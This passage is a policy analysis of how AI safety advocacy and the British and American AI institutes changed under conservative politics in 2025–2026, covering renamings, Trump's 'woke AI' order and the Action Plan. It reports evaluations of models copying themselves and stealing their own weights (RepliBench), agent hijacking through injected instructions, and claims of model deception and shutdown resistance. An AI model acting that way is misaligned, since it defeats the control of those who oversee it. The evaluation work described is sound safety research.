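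The institute's proposals took up culture-war issues. It called for AI "free from ideological agendas" and for protection against anti-religious bias. It proposed that a council of religious representatives, co-led by the White House Faith Office, advise on ethical guidelines, and that the Labor Department track the jobs lost to AI in each state. It also wanted Congress to ban models capable of superhuman persuasion, and it proposed a whistleblower programme to take reports of dangerous loss of control and of systems that promote "ideological bias".

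Some of this undermines the claim that safety policy has nothing to do with speech. An official who looks for anti-religious bias in a chatbot has to decide what counts as bias, which is what Republicans objected to when Biden's officials wrote about "harmful bias". A ban on superhuman persuasion at least targets an ability, but enforcing it would let a federal agency investigate a company because its model was too good at changing minds. Republicans who welcomed these powers under Trump would have to trust the next Democratic president with them.

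The psychologist Geoffrey Miller (2025) made the fullest appeal to religious and social conservatives in September 2025, in *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week*. He gave the talk, titled "Artificial Superintelligence would ruin everything", at an important gathering of the American nationalist right. Vance had made his name partly through speeches there, and about 1,200 people registered that year, including many administration staff. Miller told the audience he was a conservative and a parent. He thought that safety advocates leaned left and were ignoring potential allies.

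He began with the risk of extinction, saying that most AI safety experts put the chance that superintelligence would destroy humanity at 20% or more and that he put it well over 50%. But he had found many people "weirdly unconcerned" by this, so he spent most of the talk on what would happen if the technology worked as its makers hope.

- **Education:** students already use AI to avoid learning anything. Superintelligent tutors would go further and teach children the "leftist, secular, globalist" values of San Francisco.
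- **Work:** Miller compared AI systems to immigrants who take jobs and never assimilate, and complained that an administration so keen on physical borders was neglecting digital ones. Everyone would end up living on welfare paid for by AI companies.
- **Marriage:** people who got used to a perfect artificial partner would no longer want a human one.
- **Religion:** AI developers, most of them atheists in his account, were trying to build a god of their own.

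He proposed shutting down all development of superintelligence worldwide. He thought treaties and regulations would help, but he also wanted the public to treat the people building it as evil, and called them traitors to the nation and "apostates to our faith".

Miller judged the talk "pretty successful" and said it led to good questions, requests from conservative media and an interview with Steve Bannon's programme, *War Room*. His account shows that a friendly audience will listen to a case for stopping AI, but not that anyone changed a vote or a policy.

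When Miller posted the text on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who work on AI safety, the writer Kaj Sotala objected. Sotala had expected to praise an attempt to find common ground with conservatives, but Miller had included "rationalists", the community around the forum, among the people trying to replace religion with AI. Sotala thought sympathetic listeners would now discount the opinions of many of the people who had worked hardest on AI safety and governance.

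Miller replied that this was more or less deliberate. He argued that regulation and treaties could not stop reckless development without moral stigma, which he called the main social power available. He saw "zero prospect" that technical safety work would slow AI companies down, and thought it often helped them look responsible while they pushed ahead. He added that much of the community was naive and "being played".

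If the aim is a total ban, Miller loses little by attacking researchers who hope to make superintelligence safe. But the same attack hurts a group that wants conservatives to support government testing, because the testers and their methods come largely from the community he attacked. A Republican official who believed Miller would have good reason to distrust the staff of the US AISI.

The Future of Life Institute later moved closer to this kind of populism, though with a more conventional enemy in Big Tech. In March 2026 it attacked the White House's plans to override state AI laws as a gift to those companies "at the expense of our kids, our communities, and our jobs" (Future of Life Institute, 2026). It accused David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, of trying to block child safety legislation in conservative states such as Utah.

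### One policy in three versions

Pre-deployment testing is a good way to see whether the three approaches differ in substance. Suppose an advocate wants government scientists to check, before a company releases a new chatbot, whether it can guide an amateur through growing a dangerous virus.

An advocate arguing on Ball's terms would say that nobody yet knows how capable these models are and that government should hire good scientists to find out. The scientists would work with companies by agreement, publish their findings and ignore everything on the Biden list unrelated to severe danger.

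In the national security version of the case, advocates argued that an amateur terrorist with a chatbot might soon be able to do what once took a state laboratory. They said private companies could not test for this properly because they lacked access to classified knowledge. Government testers with that access could also report on how far Chinese models had advanced.

Advocates might tell a religious conservative that parents should not have to take a company's word that its product cannot help kill their children, and that humans must keep authority over machines. Miller would not make this case, because he wants nobody to build superintelligence and a test that a company can pass gives it a way to do so.

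| | Who would test | What they would look for | Would companies have to take part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Safety Under Republican Leadership* | Government scientists in partnership with companies | Major risks only | No |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | A centre within NIST, with security agencies | Weapons, hacking, deception, automated AI research | No |
| Center for AI Policy | Independent auditors | Threats to national security | Yes |
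| Hendrycks and colleagues | Government | Whether safeguards stop help with weapons | Yes |
| Future of Life Institute | Developers, under federal rules | Whether off-switches work | Yes |

The virus test itself could be identical in the first four rows, and it would be much the same as the biology test that the American and British institutes gave OpenAI's o1 in 2024, under Biden. Both Ball's terms and the security groups' proposals would have allowed that test. On this policy, the advocates were mostly giving new reasons for something the government already did.

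The choice of pitch has more effect on the government's powers around the test. Ball's version lets companies refuse. The security case tends to lead to compulsion, since it makes little sense to let a company decline a check on whether its model could help with mass murder. It also leads to secrecy. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy wanted the National Security Agency to write classified tests of hacking ability and the nuclear weapons agency to write others. There are good reasons to keep such tests secret, but secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to confirm that officials were asking only about weapons. House Republicans had complained about this kind of private channel between officials and developers.

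### Would anyone believe the new label?

In *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, the policy analyst Anton Leicht predicted that Republicans would see through a change of vocabulary. He wrote it after Vance's speech in Paris, when advocates were telling each other to learn "to speak Republican" and to call their work AI security. He imagined Saul, head of AI safety, becoming Paul, head of AI security, as in the biblical conversion. If Paul then warns Congress about loss of control and asks for limits on releasing models openly, people will notice that he looks like Saul and ask what has changed. Leicht argued that "security sounds great to Republicans" would not be an adequate answer.

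Leicht thought this had worked in 2023 because politicians knew they didn't understand AI and welcomed experts who could explain it. An advocate could talk to a conservative about national security and to a progressive about the power of big companies. By 2025 politicians had formed opinions, and an aide could find out with one search which side an expert had taken on California's safety bill. Safety had also come to look like a Biden policy, which hurt it, but it wasn't important enough to Democrats for them to protect it much.

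Leicht concluded that support from both parties "has to be bought". He argued that advocates should decide which of their 2023 proposals to give up before choosing a new name. Adding secure data centres and export controls to the old list had not worked. He also warned against easy victories that would tie the movement to other people's causes, such as broad state AI bills or alliances with industries that feared automation. Miller's appeal to workers is open to the same criticism, although Miller was trying to build a mass movement and Leicht thought the lack of public pressure was one of AI safety's main weaknesses.

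Davis does badly on Leicht's test, having described secure AI as non-partisan and then asked for one of Biden's reporting rules. The Future of Life Institute also does badly, because its moratorium is the old pause with a new name. Ball's plan does much better because it gives up both the work on bias and the prospect of early regulation. Testing for weapons is an awkward case for Leicht. If the US AISI never tested opinions, an advocate can truthfully say that nothing needs to change, and giving something up would look like admitting the critics were right. But a Republican who distrusts the institute has no reason to take the advocate's word for it.

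The Center for AI Policy thought the solution was to find Republican partners early. In a 2025 debate with other advocates, it argued that the movement should have endorsed only bills with co-sponsors from both parties. An executive order from a Democratic president could not meet that standard, and the group thought advocates had been careless to support Biden's. The order would have done little by itself, since a company could report that its model was dangerous and release it anyway. In the group's view, stronger rules would have to come from Congress, and going around Congress made legislators less willing to help.

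One advocate replied that Congress seemed unlikely to pass anything significant soon, and that people who expected dangerous AI within a few years could not wait. In the advocate's view, the order did some good even without a follow-up, because it drew attention to safety testing inside companies and gave developers that had to report bad results a reason to fix them. The advocate accepted that the Center for AI Policy might be right about the order, but the group's main point was that seeking support from both parties does no harm. Its staff had found Republican aides in 2025 open to reducing catastrophic risk and waiting to learn the administration's position.

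If opposition was that shallow, a Republican sponsor should matter more than new vocabulary, but even several sponsors may not be enough. Cruz still attacked the Future of AI Innovation Act, even though it had several Republican sponsors in 2024 and had gained his amendment on equity.

### Does the security pitch encourage a race with China?

Rivalry with China is also the standard argument against regulating American AI companies. Cruz had used it against the US AISI before the election. Brakel accused companies including DeepMind, Anthropic and Microsoft of lobbying tactics such as presenting regulation as surrender to China. An advocate who tells the White House that America has to stay ahead helps establish a premise that companies use against the advocate's proposals.

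Hendrycks and colleagues warned that the AI race could end in disaster because officials who consider defeat worse than catastrophe might accept a 10% or greater risk of losing control of AI. By contrast, before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton said that a risk of igniting the atmosphere above three in a million would be too high. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore opposed a "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, which a congressional commission had recommended. They expected China to see the project as a bid for world domination and attack it.

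"Superintelligence Strategy" proposed replacing the race with Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, modelled on nuclear deterrence. A country that suspects a rival of rushing toward superintelligence would first spy on it. It might then secretly corrupt the rival's training data, or openly launch a cyberattack on the data centre's cooling or power. Bombing the data centre would be a last resort. If each government knows that the others will do this, none has much to gain by rushing.

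*Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that this strategy differs from racing and that deterrence could prevent a race, but warns that deterrence could also start a war. If companies learn to protect their projects from hacking and other sabotage, missiles would be the only threat left. A government that wanted to keep its threat credible might then have to fire on another nuclear power's territory.

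Miller rejected the idea of a race. He told his audience that America and China are racing off a cliff, not up a mountain, and that the only winner would be the AI. Once both governments understand this, he argued, neither has any reason to cheat on a ban. This holds if both are almost certain that superintelligence would destroy them. But a government that puts the risk at 10%, and fears defeat nearly as much as extinction, will still be tempted to build it. Miller's argument therefore depends on convincing people in Washington and Beijing of a danger that he had found many people unwilling to take seriously.

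Few of the proposals that the Washington groups sent to the White House depend on a race with China. Checking whether a chatbot can help a terrorist protects Americans whatever China does. Export controls are the exception, because their purpose is to hold China back. Askonas called sanctions on Chinese AI "industrial policy for Chinese AI", since Chinese companies that cannot buy Nvidia's chips have to buy Chinese ones, which gives local chipmakers a large market. Hendrycks and colleagues, however, hoped that if America tracked its chips as carefully as uranium, China might do the same to keep its own chips away from terrorists, just as Russia accepted American help in securing its weapons materials after the Soviet Union collapsed.

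Safety advocates adopted Trump's language of dominance in AI. He had already made such dominance official policy two months before the consultation closed, and there is no direct evidence that their submissions made him more committed to it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, in *CAIS AF Submits Recommendations in Response to Administration’s AI Action Plan RFI*, wrote of the need to "stay ahead in the race to build a world-changing technology". Americans for Responsible Innovation cited the talented staff of China's new AI safety body as a reason for America to lead in making AI reliable. Even the Future of Life Institute, in asking for a moratorium, argued that human control of AI was critical to American "national security dominance".

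## What did renaming the British and American institutes change?

Britain and the United States both removed the word "safety" from their institutes' names in the first half of 2025. Both countries kept testing whether AI models could help with weapons and hacking, but stopped treating fairness as part of the same work. They differed on loss of control over AI, which British ministers kept in their institute's work and the American commerce secretary left off the renamed institute's list of tasks.

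### Vance in Paris

The change of tone became public on 11 February 2025 at a summit in Paris, part of the series that began at Bletchley. Vance (2025) told delegates in *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* that safety had been the theme of an earlier summit and that he would talk about "AI opportunity" instead. He argued that restricting the technology now would protect established companies and paralyse one of the most promising inventions in generations.

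Vance also wanted AI to stay free of "ideological bias" and said his government would not let American AI become a tool for "authoritarian censorship". He complained that European law made American companies police "so-called misinformation". He thought governments should stop a predator from reaching a child online, but that this was quite different from stopping an adult from reading an opinion that officials consider misinformation.

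Vance left some room for safety work. *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025), a favourable column, quoted his assurance that not "all concerns about safety go out the window". But Axios reported that US AISI staff had not been invited to the summit, so the American government's own experts were not there to explain which concerns should stay. Neither the United States nor Britain signed the summit's declaration.

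### Britain's AI Security Institute

Three days later Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in Britain's Labour government, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* lists the dangers the AI Security Institute would study: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Vance had drawn a similar distinction between child abuse and opinions.

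In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle described the staff as scientists who did not look into freedom of speech or decide what counts as discrimination. "They are not politicians – nor should they be," he said. His remarks directly answered House Republicans' complaint that words like "harmful bias" let officials impose their own views, though he didn't mention the Republicans.

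He also reported some of the scientists' results. Models had first performed at PhD level on sets of chemistry and biology questions in 2024, and testers had found a way around the safeguards of every model they examined.

The press release doesn't mention loss of control, so Meyer (2025) concluded in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* that the institute no longer seemed to be focusing on the danger of AI "running amok". But Meyer first published the story the evening before the speech, in which Kyle told the conference that the institute's researchers wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control. He said that losing control of advanced systems would be "catastrophic" and "must be avoided at all costs".

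In a letter on 24 February to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee, Kyle (2025) explained that other parts of the technology department would deal with bias. He named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing discrimination by AI, and the department's work on AI assurance, meaning checks that organisations are adopting the technology responsibly. He also cited the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, to warn that some risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them.

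Of the official changes in 2025, the British renaming came closest to the separation that safety advocates wanted. The institute's testers would deal with catastrophe and crime, and others would still be responsible for bias. An American official would have found it hard to leave bias to others in government, because the Trump administration objected to federal work on equity wherever it took place.

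Kyle instructed the institute to test models from any country, but said that Britain couldn't discuss the results publicly and would share them with its allies. This weakened his plan as an answer to suspicious Republicans, because outsiders would have to trust that the testers were asking only about security.

### Had security always been the focus?

Ian Hogarth, who had chaired the institute since its launch, said in the announcement that its focus "from the start has been on security". The UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), a written ministerial statement issued on the day of Kyle's letter, also said that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on". Kyle promised that the work "won't change".

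The founding remit was wider than this. In 2023 the UK government wrote that "both AI safety and security are in scope". It planned to test societal impacts including psychological effects and privacy as well as bias, partly by studying how people used models after their release. The testing priorities included cybercrime but didn't mention fraud or child sexual abuse, which Kyle made prominent in 2025.

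The institute had also acted on the societal part of its remit. Meyer pointed out that it had invited grant applications on whether AI could manipulate public opinion, or reinforce social biases when used in transport and emergency services.

Hogarth's claim is easier to defend if he meant testing models before release. The published results of the joint test of OpenAI's o1, for example, contain nothing on bias. The institute seems to have used its privileged access to developers mainly for security, and to have studied society in other ways, such as through grants. If so, Kyle gave up a kind of test that might have alarmed House Republicans but that the institute had used little.

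People who worked on bias still had reason to worry. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body whose work the founding plan had promised to build on, told Meyer it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for these harms. Kyle named two programmes in his letter ten days later, but he did not say that either would test the most advanced models for bias, which the 2023 plan had promised to do.

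### The American institute becomes CAISI

The US AISI nearly lost much of its staff before it was renamed. On 19 February 2025, Axios and Bloomberg reported that the administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 of the roughly 3,400 people at NIST. According to Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency*, the targets were employees on probation, which usually lasts a year. The institute was so new that most of its staff were still on probation. It also had no permanent leader, since its director, Elizabeth Kelly, had announced her departure two weeks earlier.

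It isn't clear that the cuts were aimed at AI safety. They were part of a government-wide drive by DOGE, the cost-cutting team led by Musk. Axios noted that officials might have been targeting the institute's subject or just the employees who were easiest to fire. The same cuts threatened more than half the staff of CHIPS for America, which subsidises chip factories and had nothing to do with speech or safety.

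Advocates defended the institute against cuts on grounds of security and competition. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy said the country would lose the "eyes and ears" it needed to spot nuclear and biological risks. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called the cuts "a gift to China". The institute survived, and Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) describes it as "narrowly dodging" the worst cuts.

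Howard Lutnick, the new commerce secretary, may not have needed much persuading. At his confirmation hearing in January, he had praised NIST's scientists and their understanding of AI. He also said America should set light-touch standards for AI, as it had for cybersecurity, and get the rest of the world to adopt them.

Republicans had already been considering new names for the American institute. Jay Obernolte's bill of late 2024 would have made it the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability, and MacKenzie reported that Obernolte was still planning to reintroduce the bill at the time Britain renamed its institute. On 29 May 2025, Axios reported that the new name would be the Center for AI Safety and Leadership, so the Commerce Department was apparently planning to keep the disputed word "safety". Five days later, Lutnick announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation without explaining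 the switch.

In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick justified changing the American institute by complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The charge is puzzling because House Republicans had objected mainly to work on bias and misinformation, and Lutnick himself made national security the new center's main reason for testing models. He gave no example, and the institute had never had the power to regulate anybody.

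The remark should also worry advocates who hoped that "security" would be a safer word. If a commerce secretary can accuse people of using national security to disguise censorship, calling catastrophic risk a security problem will not protect it from that accusation.

The tasks Lutnick listed for CAISI were more familiar than his rhetoric. It would make voluntary agreements with developers, help write guidance and voluntary standards, and test models for abilities that might threaten national security, concentrating on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". FedScoop judged that its main role looked "more or less the same", and Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) also reported that guidance, testing and evaluation would continue.

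Some of CAISI's listed duties were new. It was to assess the AI systems of America's adversaries and look for backdoors, which are hidden ways into a system, and for foreign influence. It would also represent the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. The office responsible for testing companies' models would therefore also protect their products from foreign regulators.

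Ted Cruz had dismissed the existential dangers of AI as "all theoretical", and someone who agrees with him could read Lutnick's word "demonstrable" as an instruction to ignore those dangers, including loss of control. The wording doesn't forbid work on loss of control, since a model that evades its developers could plainly threaten national security. But an official who wanted to test for this would have to argue that the risk was demonstrable.

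### The research consortium

The AI Safety Institute Consortium, a less prominent body, provides the clearest evidence of what American officials wanted to remove. NIST created this network of companies, universities and nonprofits to help work out how to measure AI systems. In its original invitation, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), NIST asked for expertise in 17 areas, including "AI Safety", "Responsible AI" and "AI Fairness". One of the consortium's tasks was to develop tools for authenticating digital content.

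In early March 2025 NIST sent members a revised research agreement. The agreement required the scientists to remove those three terms from their objectives, according to Biometric Update's *As Trump's AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked*. The change followed Trump's January order against "ideological bias" and "engineered social agendas" in AI.

Objections to ideology could explain why officials removed "fairness", but not why they removed "safety", unless they thought the two belonged together. Many advocates then hoped to keep catastrophic risk out of the culture war, but the administration did not make that distinction, at least in this document.

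NIST's current list, updated in October 2026, has 11 areas. Ten were on the 2023 list, including data, measurement, system design, explainability and economic analysis, and one, security vulnerabilities, is new. Seven areas from 2023 are gone, including the three terms from March 2025, "Trustworthy AI", the study of how people and AI work together, and red-teaming. Red-teaming is a standard way of finding security vulnerabilities, so officials may have thought the new heading covered it.

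On the list, NIST asks for experts in "Super Intelligence Governance". The term reflects a federal naming rule and not the fears of safety advocates. In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", as Giella (2026) explained in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

The consortium kept "safety" in its name for almost a year after the institute was renamed. On 29 May 2026 NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium, invited new members and told it to concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption. It is hard to judge how much this changed in practice. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* pointed out that the agency had never published records of the consortium's meetings or achievements.

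NIST divided the renamed consortium into six task groups, two of which bear on the argument about speech. One is a chemical and biological security group from the old consortium. NIST said it was "restarting" this group, so work had lapsed for a time even on a subject that nobody in this debate called censorship.

The other is the Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations group. It works with IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, on misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack. NIST was thus sponsoring work on bias and misinformation again fourteen months after it told scientists to stop referring to fairness. This time the aim was to let intelligence analysts rely on language models, and a model that distorts the facts is a security problem for them.

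### Kept, dropped and added

The table compares the institutes' old and new remits. The US comparison starts from Biden's order, the tests the US AISI ran in 2024 and the consortium's first list.

| Subject | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Kept | Kept |
| Cyberattacks | Kept | Kept |
| Testing by agreement with developers | Kept | Kept |
| Loss of control | Kept | Missing from the 2025 task list |
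| Bias and fairness | Left to other government programmes | "Fairness" dropped in 2025; bias back in 2026 for intelligence work |
| Misinformation and influence | Not named in the 2025 announcement | Foreign influence added in 2025; misinformation back in 2026 for intelligence work |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Added | Missing from the 2025 task list |
| Models from other countries | More emphasis | Added, with a focus on adversaries |
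| Opposing foreign regulation | Not in the remit | Added |

The 2023 plan had already covered open-source systems, so Kyle's promise to test models "open or closed" was not new. He went beyond the plan by insisting on testing models wherever they came from, and in the same speech he cited China's DeepSeek as an example of how suddenly the technology could advance.

### Does a security remit neglect faulty systems?

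On the day of Kyle's speech, the Center for AI Policy warned in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) that the new British remit left out an important kind of danger. The group explained that English speakers use "safety" for things that may fail by themselves, such as aircraft, and "security" for protection against attack. Every harm on the British list had a perpetrator, so the list did not cover a model that malfunctions while running a water system or an electricity grid. The group compared this to worrying about who is flying an aeroplane but not about its condition.

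The group did not object to the British institute's new name and told American policymakers they could copy it, provided that the US AISI continued to study faults in AI systems as well as misuse. It added that models had already shown strategic deception and resistance to shutdown.

The objection fits the British press release but not what the institute did next. In April 2025 the institute published RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks that test whether a model could copy itself and keep running without permission. This is research on loss of control, a danger that does not depend on a human attacker. The tasks cover obtaining money and computing power, stealing the model's own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), installing copies on other machines and keeping them running. None of the five models tested posed a credible threat of doing all this, but the best, Anthropic's Claude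 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks.

That July the AI Security Institute also launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on making AI systems behave as people intend. The institute, which has since become part of the Cabinet Office, now describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. It also develops and tests ways to reduce those risks. Its stated mission is not limited to harm that people cause deliberately.

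The institute kept some of its work on how AI influences people. In 2025 its researchers and academic colleagues published experiments on what makes a model persuasive, in which almost 77,000 people discussed political questions with chatbots. Reports that Britain had dropped all work on opinion were therefore too sweeping. Meyer, for instance, wrote that the institute had explicitly given up work on AI-fuelled disinformation, but the announcement mentions only bias and freedom of speech.

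The Center for AI Policy also worried about ordinary malfunctions, and here it had a better point. If a control system misreads a sensor and shuts down part of a power grid, it is neither escaping human control nor helping a criminal. Kyle mentioned critical infrastructure when he warned about risks from models themselves, but he left the assurance programme with the general task of making sure organisations use AI safely.

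The objection applies more strongly to CAISI. Every example of risk Lutnick listed involves an attacker or a foreign adversary, as did most of what CAISI looked for in its September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek's models. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. Besides measuring performance and cost, it tried to hijack agents (AI systems that carry out tasks for a user) by feeding them malicious instructions. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents based on the American models.

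In the same evaluation, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. To get that figure, officials had to decide which statements about political subjects were misleading. House Republicans had feared that government testers would make such judgments about unreleased American models. DeepSeek's models were already public, so CAISI had no private channel to press for changes. Still, the testers judged political speech even under a security remit, because foreign propaganda counts as a security matter.

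Some American work on faulty systems continued. Besides the group that studies flawed reasoning for intelligence analysts, NIST's consortium has another that develops ways to check whether an AI system meets its design requirements and is good enough for its intended use. This work covers some of the malfunctions that worried the Center for AI Policy, but it is very different from testing whether a powerful model would deceive the people in charge of it.

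### Did advocates bring about the new names?

No direct evidence connects safety advocates to either decision, and neither government credited them. Kyle said the new name matched what most people would expect such an institute to do. Lutnick said he was freeing innovators from censorship and regulation.

In Britain, the timing suggests that Washington influenced the change more than advocates did. Meyer read it as part of a strategy of "falling into lockstep" with Trump, and Britain had just joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris declaration. Vance's speech itself can hardly have been the cause, because Kyle also announced a new team with the Home Office and an agreement with Anthropic, and ministers are unlikely to have arranged all that in the three days after the speech. Trump's election three months earlier could have influenced them, but so could their own plans for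 economic growth. Kyle argued that businesses would use AI only if they could trust it.

Advocates treated the British decision as one they had to accept. "The title above the door may change," Carson said, "but the work needs to go on." The Center for AI Policy's objection shows that it thought the narrower focus might be dangerous.

The case that advocates had influence is somewhat stronger in the United States. Dean Ball had suggested the label "AI security" in December 2024 and was working in the White House by the time of Lutnick's announcement. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy had told the administration that keeping the tests mattered more than keeping the US AISI. CAISI's focus on hacking and on biological and chemical weapons is close to what both had recommended.

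The new name and the survival of the testing both have explanations other than the advocates' influence. In 2024 Obernolte had proposed removing "safety" from the name, and the name Lutnick chose contains neither "safety" nor "security". The survival of the testing is also weak evidence of their influence, because Lutnick had praised NIST's work on AI weeks before the advocates sent their proposals to the White House.

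## What did the 2025 "woke AI" order and AI Action Plan do to safety policy?

On 23 July 2025, the White House published its AI Action Plan and Trump signed Executive Order 14319 against "woke AI". The plan kept most of the government's work on weapons, hacking and the testing of frontier models, and proposed new research on understanding and controlling those models. The order dealt with the opinions that chatbots express and gave federal officials a reason to judge them, even though Lutnick had complained about censorship when he renamed the US AISI seven weeks earlier.

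### The order

Trump's order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* called "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) "an existential threat to reliable AI". Safety advocates usually reserve "existential" for threats to human survival, but Trump meant that DEI makes AI inaccurate. He defined DEI to include distorting facts about race or sex, manipulating how often different groups appear in a model's output, and discriminating by race or sex. He also included concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. A tester can check whether a model has a historical fact wrong, but whether it is wrong to mention systemic racism depends partly on the tester's politics.

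Trump gave three examples of "woke AI". The first was the Gemini image generator's false pictures of historical figures, which House staff had also cited. In the second, a model refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but made them for other races. In the third, a model told a user not to "misgender" anyone, even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The first two examples concern images, but the order's binding rules cover only large language models (LLMs), which Trump defined as systems that answer in natural language.

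Agencies may buy only LLMs developed according to two principles:

- **Truth-seeking:** a model must answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and admit uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality:** a model must not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not deliberately build in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

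The last condition lets a company sell a model with a slant if it is open about the slant. Trump told the White House budget office to let companies meet this condition by disclosing, for example, the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any user types a question.

Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* names David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, two of Trump's AI advisers, as the order's designers. Sacks told reporters that "really DEI is the main one," although the order's principle of neutrality sounds general.

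Trump also limited the order to what agencies buy, writing that the government should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private marketplace". He asked for exceptions for national security systems and told officials to avoid, where practicable, demanding a model's weights. If a seller breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the seller for the cost of removing the model.

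The order contains nothing about testing models for weapons or hacking capabilities, and no instruction for developers to drop their safeguards against dangerous requests. On any ordinary reading, a refusal to explain how to make a nerve agent is not a partisan judgment.

### What sellers must show

The budget office's guidance came out on 11 December 2025, three weeks after Trump's deadline. Its director, Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, repeated the two principles but left out the words "such as DEI", so on paper the neutrality rule applies equally to dogmas of the right. He told agencies to request four things from every seller of an LLM:

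- an acceptable use policy, which explains what customers may and may not do with the model;
- a model, system or data card, which typically summarises training, known risks and test scores;
- tutorials or guides for users;
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles.

Large developers produce most of this anyway, so an ordinary sale takes little extra work. Agencies can ask for more when the use calls for it, as with a chatbot that answers the public. The longer list includes system prompts, the kinds of output that content moderation and safety filters block, any changes made to comply with foreign regulation, and the results of the seller's own bias tests. As an example of a bias test, Vought suggested giving a model matched pairs of questions on political subjects and comparing the answers.

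A year and a half earlier, Cruz had tried to stop agencies from recommending equity assessments to developers. Now Trump's budget office was inviting agencies to collect bias tests, and its example was political bias, not racial bias. The request about filters is broad enough to cover a model's refusals to answer questions about anthrax as well as its refusals to insult people. However, Vought told agencies to ask only about matters directly relevant to the principles.

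The guidance does not cover agencies' work on tests and standards for general use, and this exclusion is its most useful part for work on catastrophic risk. Vought gave methods for red-teaming AI capabilities as an example. CAISI could therefore keep developing tests for weapons and hacking without building the two principles into them. National security systems are also exempt, although Vought encouraged agencies to apply the guidance to them where practicable. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

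Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. In May the Department of Energy (2026) told its contracting staff to put the principles into all new solicitations and orders for LLMs. Jenner & Block's *GSA issues a revised proposed clause governing AI data safeguarding requirements* compares two drafts of a clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the government. In March GSA proposed that contractors make "commercial efforts" to ensure that a model followed the principles. In June it removed that qualifier, which would make contractors responsible for the result even when the model came from another company that they had little power over.

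GSA softened the clause in the version it issued around the start of October 2026. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) reported that GSA had cut the phrase "unbiased AI principles" from most of the clause and asked only for "reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law expert at George Washington University, reacted with "Hallelujah" and thought the changes showed how "unworkable" the original requirement was. But GSA kept the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation said she did not know exactly what that meant, and feared it could be code for refusing to work with companies whose content officials dislike.

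The Pentagon followed on 20 October with sample contract language. Its buyers must comply with the White House directives but can adapt the wording to the risk of each purchase, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026).

### What the plan kept and what it cut

The plan is mostly about building AI faster, with long sections on data centres, electricity and exports. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), a copy of the plan in a database of AI policies, shows how much safety work officials included.

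On biosecurity, the AI Action Plan proposed requiring every institution with federal research funding to use suppliers of synthetic DNA that screen orders for dangerous sequences and verify their customers. It called for enforcing this rule rather than relying on a promise from each institution, and for a way for suppliers to share data about suspicious customers. The Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* describes the screening rule as one of the center's main recommendations. It also traces the funding condition through an earlier Trump order to Biden's revoked order on AI, so at least one of Biden's measures against biological weapons continued under Trump.

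The cyber proposals included a centre where operators of critical infrastructure could share information about AI-related threats, and plans for responding when AI systems fail. The response plans cover some of the ordinary malfunctions that the Center for AI Policy had feared a security agenda would miss. Officials also wanted to add AI to the incident playbooks of CISA, an agency that many Republicans associated with censorship.

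The AI Action Plan confirmed the testing duties that Lutnick had given CAISI, and named radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons as well as biological and chemical ones. It did not require companies to submit models. It also called for a better science of evaluation, places to test new systems, and meetings at least twice a year where agencies and researchers could compare methods.

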